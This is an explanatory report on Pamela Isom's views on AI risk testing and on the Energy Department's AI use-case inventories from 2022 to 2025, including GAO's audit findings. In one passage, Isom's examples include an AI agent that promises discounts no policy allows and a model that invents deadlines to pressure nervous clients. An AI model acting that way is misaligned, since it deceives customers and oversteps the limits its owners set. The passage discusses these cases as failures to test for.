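In March 2022, Isom argued that AI in critical infrastructure needed a robust risk framework. NIST has since taken up that concern. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a version of NIST's framework for such systems, including industrial controls. The profile was still a concept note in April 2026.

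### Isom on AI risk since 2022

Isom now runs a consulting firm, IsAdvice & Consulting, and teaches AI governance. In 2025 the Navy's ship and weapons engineering command chose the firm for an exercise in testing AI systems, according to the American Security Project. Isom worked on red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and purple teams, which combine attackers and defenders. Her consulting business gives her a commercial interest in organizations taking AI risks seriously, though her views are largely consistent with those she held in government.

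The biggest change is in where Isom expects trouble to start. At DOE she talked a great deal about adversaries. In CyberArk's *Red teaming AI governance*, a podcast from 14 January 2026, her main example is an AI agent that promises customers discounts or airline tickets that no policy allows. Nobody has attacked the agent, but its owners never tested how it behaved outside the cases they expected when they trained it. In another example, a model learns that nervous clients decide faster and starts inventing deadlines.

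Isom recommends testing the organization along with the model. The test should show how long the company would take to find out about the airline ticket and who could step in. She distinguishes this from auditing, which checks whether people follow written procedures, while a red team looks for failures that the procedures missed. One of her clients sends an AI agent posing as a student through its enrollment process to see how staff respond. Her advice to security leaders for 2026 was not to "over-delegate authority" to AI and to set clear limits on what it may decide.

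She was more specific about those limits in May 2026, in the episode *LeAnn Oliver and Pamela Isom* of her podcast, AI or Not. She would not want an AI to decide whether to shut down the grid, whether to disconnect a microgrid (a small local network) from the main grid when conditions are uncertain, or whether to carry out a medical intervention. People may be unable to undo these decisions. She was less definite about national security, since agencies are already building more AI into their defenses.

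Isom also argued for testing against events that seem very unlikely, such as a self-driving car encountering snow in Hawaii. Her guest Oliver, a former DOE colleague, was not fully convinced, and thought it reasonable to test for Hawaiian weather first and for Alaskan weather only if the car was going to be sold in Alaska. That would be cheaper, but it relies on someone noticing when the conditions have changed.

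## What did the department's 2022 list of AI uses show, and did it meet the order?

DOE formally met the order's requirement for a public inventory by posting a list of 45 AI uses in July 2022. But nearly all of them were research projects, and 34 came from one laboratory. For almost every entry, DOE did not say whether the system was in use yet. The list was therefore a poor guide to how the department used AI, though this was partly due to the instructions DOE had to follow.

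### What agencies had to report

Executive Order 13960 gave the federal Chief Information Officers Council until early February 2021 to write instructions for the inventories, but the council didn't publish them until that October. The council defined a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. Agencies had to send their inventories to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and say which entries the public could see.

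The form had nine questions, and agencies had to answer five of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, gives those five in its audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The other four appear as column headings in DOE's list.

| Question | What it asked for | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name of the use case, and the agency and office responsible | Yes |
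| 2 | Names and email addresses of contacts | Yes |
| 3 | Summary of up to 200 words, including the system's inputs and outputs | Yes |
| 4 | Lifecycle stage: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year | Yes |
| 5 | AI techniques | No |
| 6 | Whether the agency trained the system, where the training data came from, and whether the data are catalogued or public | No |
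| 7 | Whether the agency has the code, can keep testing it, and can monitor or audit the system's performance | No |
| 8 | The information system to which the AI belongs | No |
| 9 | Whether to withhold the entry from the public, and why | Yes |

The optional questions were the most relevant to trustworthiness. An agency that can't audit a system's performance will struggle to meet the order's principle on regular monitoring, but it could leave question 7 blank. The form had no questions about risk or compliance with the nine principles. An agency could fill in every required field without doing any of the work AITO's playbook was meant to support.

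The four choices for the lifecycle stage were also too narrow, with no option for research or a pilot project. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" for some of its medical systems because none of the choices was accurate, and GAO marked this as an error.

### The 45 entries

The Department of Energy's posted list has 34 entries from Idaho National Laboratory, which specializes in nuclear energy, 10 from the Office of Electricity at headquarters and one from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Idaho's entries are mostly about reactors, nuclear fuel and materials, and protecting industrial equipment from hackers. One person is the contact for all 34 Idaho entries, and another for all 10 from the Office of Electricity. This suggests that a few people answered a request for entries and most of the department did not.

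Eight of the Office of Electricity's entries have different names but the same summary. Each describes a project to "explore the use of big data" and AI on readings from phasor measurement units, devices that take precisely timed measurements of the power grid. They are probably separate projects in one research program, but the summaries don't show how they differ.

Other entries are more informative. Idaho's "Smart Contingency Analysis Neural Network" was meant to predict which equipment failures would endanger a power grid. Utilities usually check the effect of each component failing alone, because checking every pair takes too much computing. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check but 499,500 possible pairs. Idaho aimed to find the dangerous pairs with 90 percent accuracy and half the computing. The summary doesn't specify whether the errors are dangerous pairs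 the model misses or safe ones it flags, a difference that would matter a great deal to a grid operator.

Another Idaho project trained a neural network to analyze radiation measurements and ran it on a computer aboard the International Space Station. It returned "zero errors" in 100 hours of training. In context, this seems to mean that radiation did not disrupt the computing, not that the network identified every radiation source correctly.

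The entry closest to Isom's interests is Idaho's "Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence". Researchers would develop ways to reverse-engineer AI systems, exploit their weaknesses, assess the risks and repair the flaws. They hoped to produce measures of risk and best practices for engineers. AITO had warned about such adversarial attacks, and the research could have supplied the playbook with tested mitigations. The project is an odd fit for a list of AI uses, though, because it treats AI as the problem to solve.

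A few entries barely involve AI. Idaho's "Infrastructure eXpression" translated features of industrial control systems into a format that automated security tools could read, as groundwork for later machine learning. The summary of "Resilient Attack Interceptor for Intelligent Devices" does not mention AI or machine learning.

Only Brookhaven's entry has a lifecycle stage, "Problem Scoping", which was not one of the four choices. The department left the optional questions blank for every entry. It also posted a shorter version of the list, with the same 45 entries but no columns for the lifecycle stage or for withholding an entry from the public.

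The list omits 15 of the 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, which Isom had toured that March. None of the four laboratories whose scientists wrote the AI@DOE report has an entry. The order excludes national security systems, which could partly explain why the weapons laboratories are missing, but not why Argonne and Oak Ridge are.

### Was it 117, 45 or none?

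GAO published its audit in December 2023, after reviewing the fiscal 2022 inventories of the large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of 1,241 use cases to OMB. DOE reported 117, the third most after NASA (390) and the Department of Commerce (285). GAO counted none of DOE's 117 as public, even though DOE had posted 45 use cases on its website.

GAO counted a use case as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable, and it treated blank answers as not disclosed. DOE later told GAO that it would add the missing information, "i.e., lifecycle stage and use case releasability", so it had probably left both questions blank in its submission to OMB. GAO's count of zero public use cases for DOE therefore reflects how DOE filled in the form and doesn't mean that DOE had kept its whole inventory secret. Counting blanks as undisclosed had a large effect on the government-wide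 figures, since DOE's entries made up a third of the 353 that GAO counted as undisclosed.

The difference between 117 and 45 is harder to explain. GAO found duplicate names in DOE's submission, but its example covered only eight use cases across four agencies, so duplicates are unlikely to account for more than a few of the 72 missing entries. DOE might have held some back as sensitive, but then it should have answered the question about withholding them. It might have removed research projects, but most of the 45 it published are research. Or it may have sent OMB a later, longer list. Neither DOE nor GAO has published an explanation, and the two totals can't be reconciled without the submission.

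The posted list also differs from the submission to OMB in that each of its 45 entries has a single "No", apparently in answer to whether DOE should withhold the entry. DOE seems to have left that question blank in the submission.

### How GAO rated the department

Despite these problems, GAO gave DOE full marks on the four requirements that clearly applied to it:

- preparing an inventory
- planning how to update it and how to fix or retire systems that did not comply with the order
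- making the inventory public
- naming a responsible AI official

DOE did better than many agencies on planning for updates and compliance, since eight, including Commerce and the Department of Homeland Security, had no plan. GAO did not hold DOE to a requirement on regulating AI, because the department reported that it had no authority to do so. A requirement to follow OMB's guidance on buying and using AI was on hold because OMB had not finished the guidance.

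These ratings measured whether an inventory existed. GAO assessed quality separately and faulted DOE's inventory for missing information and duplicate names. Fifteen of the 20 agencies with inventories had faults of this kind, including every agency that, like DOE, reported more than six use cases.

GAO made one recommendation to DOE, to add the required information and make the inventory follow the instructions. DOE agreed on 15 November 2023 and promised to finish by 1 March 2024. That month it moved the deadline to the end of the year, and GAO left the recommendation open.

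DOE's reply is also the best evidence of AITO's part in the inventory. Jonnie Bradley, a senior program manager at AITO, signed it more than a year after Isom left. GAO lists DOE's responsible AI official, whose duties included managing the inventory data, as a "Senior Program Manager", and this was quite possibly Bradley. Other agencies most often gave the job to a chief technology officer or chief data officer, who would have had more standing to demand entries from colleagues.

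AITO therefore probably compiled the 2022 list as well, though DOE did not say who did. Isom's role in it is unclear. AITO already had the AI Exchange database, so it is surprising that the list included only two laboratories. Either the database held little from the other 15, or DOE drew on it very selectively.

### Research that should not have counted

The order excludes research and development, so most of the 2022 list seems to fall outside it. About 20 of the 45 summaries describe what a project "will" do, and several others describe goals or finished studies. The Office of Electricity's Grid Resilience and Intelligence Platform is one of the few entries that sound like working tools. It combines utility data with physical models to estimate how a major storm would affect the grid.

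GAO faulted nine other agencies, but not DOE, for including a total of 277 research projects. The most likely reason is an exception in the council's guidance, which GAO described in its response to a complaint from Veterans Affairs. An agency could list a research project if it had produced "an agency product", such as a research paper, or if the agency had used the results or planned to. Laboratory scientists write papers about most of their work, so this exception could cover nearly any DOE project. GAO did not say whether it had applied the exception to DOE. It also reviewed the 117 entries sent to OMB, which may have been a different mix from the 45 on the website.

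A DOE spokesperson told FedScoop in 2023 that the earlier inventory had suffered from "a lack of clear guidance" on what counted as a use case and what counted as research (*Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House*). This is a reasonable defense for including research projects, but it does little to explain why DOE left out the lifecycle stage, since the instructions for that question were clear.

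It also doesn't explain why DOE missed some working systems. The department's 2023 inventory includes a groundwater model that its Office of Legacy Management, which looks after former nuclear sites, had been using since 2003. That office has no entries in the 2022 list. DOE evidently decided that the model was AI, though that is debatable.

Many other agencies did worse in the first year. Researchers at Stanford University's RegLab reported in December 2022 that about half or more of agencies had filed no inventory. Parker (2023) testified to the Senate that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses by 10 May 2023. GAO's figure of 20 out of 23 is much better than Stanford's partly because GAO reviewed only large civilian agencies and counted inventories sent to OMB even if they were not public.

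### The inventory since 2022

Congress made the inventory a legal requirement in December 2022, with the Advancing American AI Act. DOE's totals have varied widely since then:

| Inventory | Public entries | DOE's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 | first list |
| 2023 | about 180 | clearer guidance on research |
| 2024 | about 79 | clearer definition of research |
| 2025 | 340 | none reported |

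The 2024 figure is calculated from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which reports that DOE's 2025 total was 330 percent higher than the year before. DOE's explanation for the drop in 2024 comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DOE attributed both a fourfold rise and a fall of more than half to clarifications of the same rule, so the totals can't show whether the department was using more AI or less.

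Few if any of the original 45 entries remained on the 2023 list. About 130 of the new entries came from the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which had none in 2022. Idaho fell from 34 entries to two, and the Office of Electricity from 10 to none. DOE told FedScoop that it might have left out projects that were inactive during the reporting period, and that researchers often move on to other work. That could explain some of the missing entries, but it is hard to believe that nearly every project stopped within a year.

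In both years, about three-quarters of the entries came from the National Energy Technology Laboratory. It is the only laboratory that DOE runs with its own employees, which may have made it easier for headquarters to get a full answer. The lists seem to depend heavily on which laboratories replied.

More laboratories took part in 2023, but they counted AI uses differently. In the Department of Energy's published list, Fermilab listed individual projects, such as software that simulates showers of particles. Livermore's ten entries are mostly whole fields of research, including "Quantum computing and information systems". Brookhaven listed a plan to train a model on more than five years of records from its particle accelerator and use it in running the machine. DOE had to decide whether such a project was research or operations, and this time chose to report it.

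The 2023 form added a column for whether each use was consistent with Executive Order 13960. That column and the one for lifecycle stage appear to be blank in the entries from Brookhaven, Fermilab, Idaho and Livermore. Only nine of the roughly 180 entries had a date when the system went into use, so most of the systems were probably still in development.

By 2025 DOE had the fourth-largest inventory in the government, with 340 of 3,611 use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The rules still exempt most basic and applied research, unless it aims to create an application for the agency's own use. DOE also publishes a separate count of licenses for common AI products, according to its *2025 AI Use Case Inventory*. That page cites OMB's April 2025 memo as the rule it follows and does not mention Executive Order 13960.

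The 2025 inventory includes the kind of working system that was mostly missing in 2022. Since January 2025, DOE has used AI from the company Dataminr to report incidents around its sites, including NNSA sites. DOE says the tool takes the place of "a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). The inventory gives no information on how the department manages the tool's risks.
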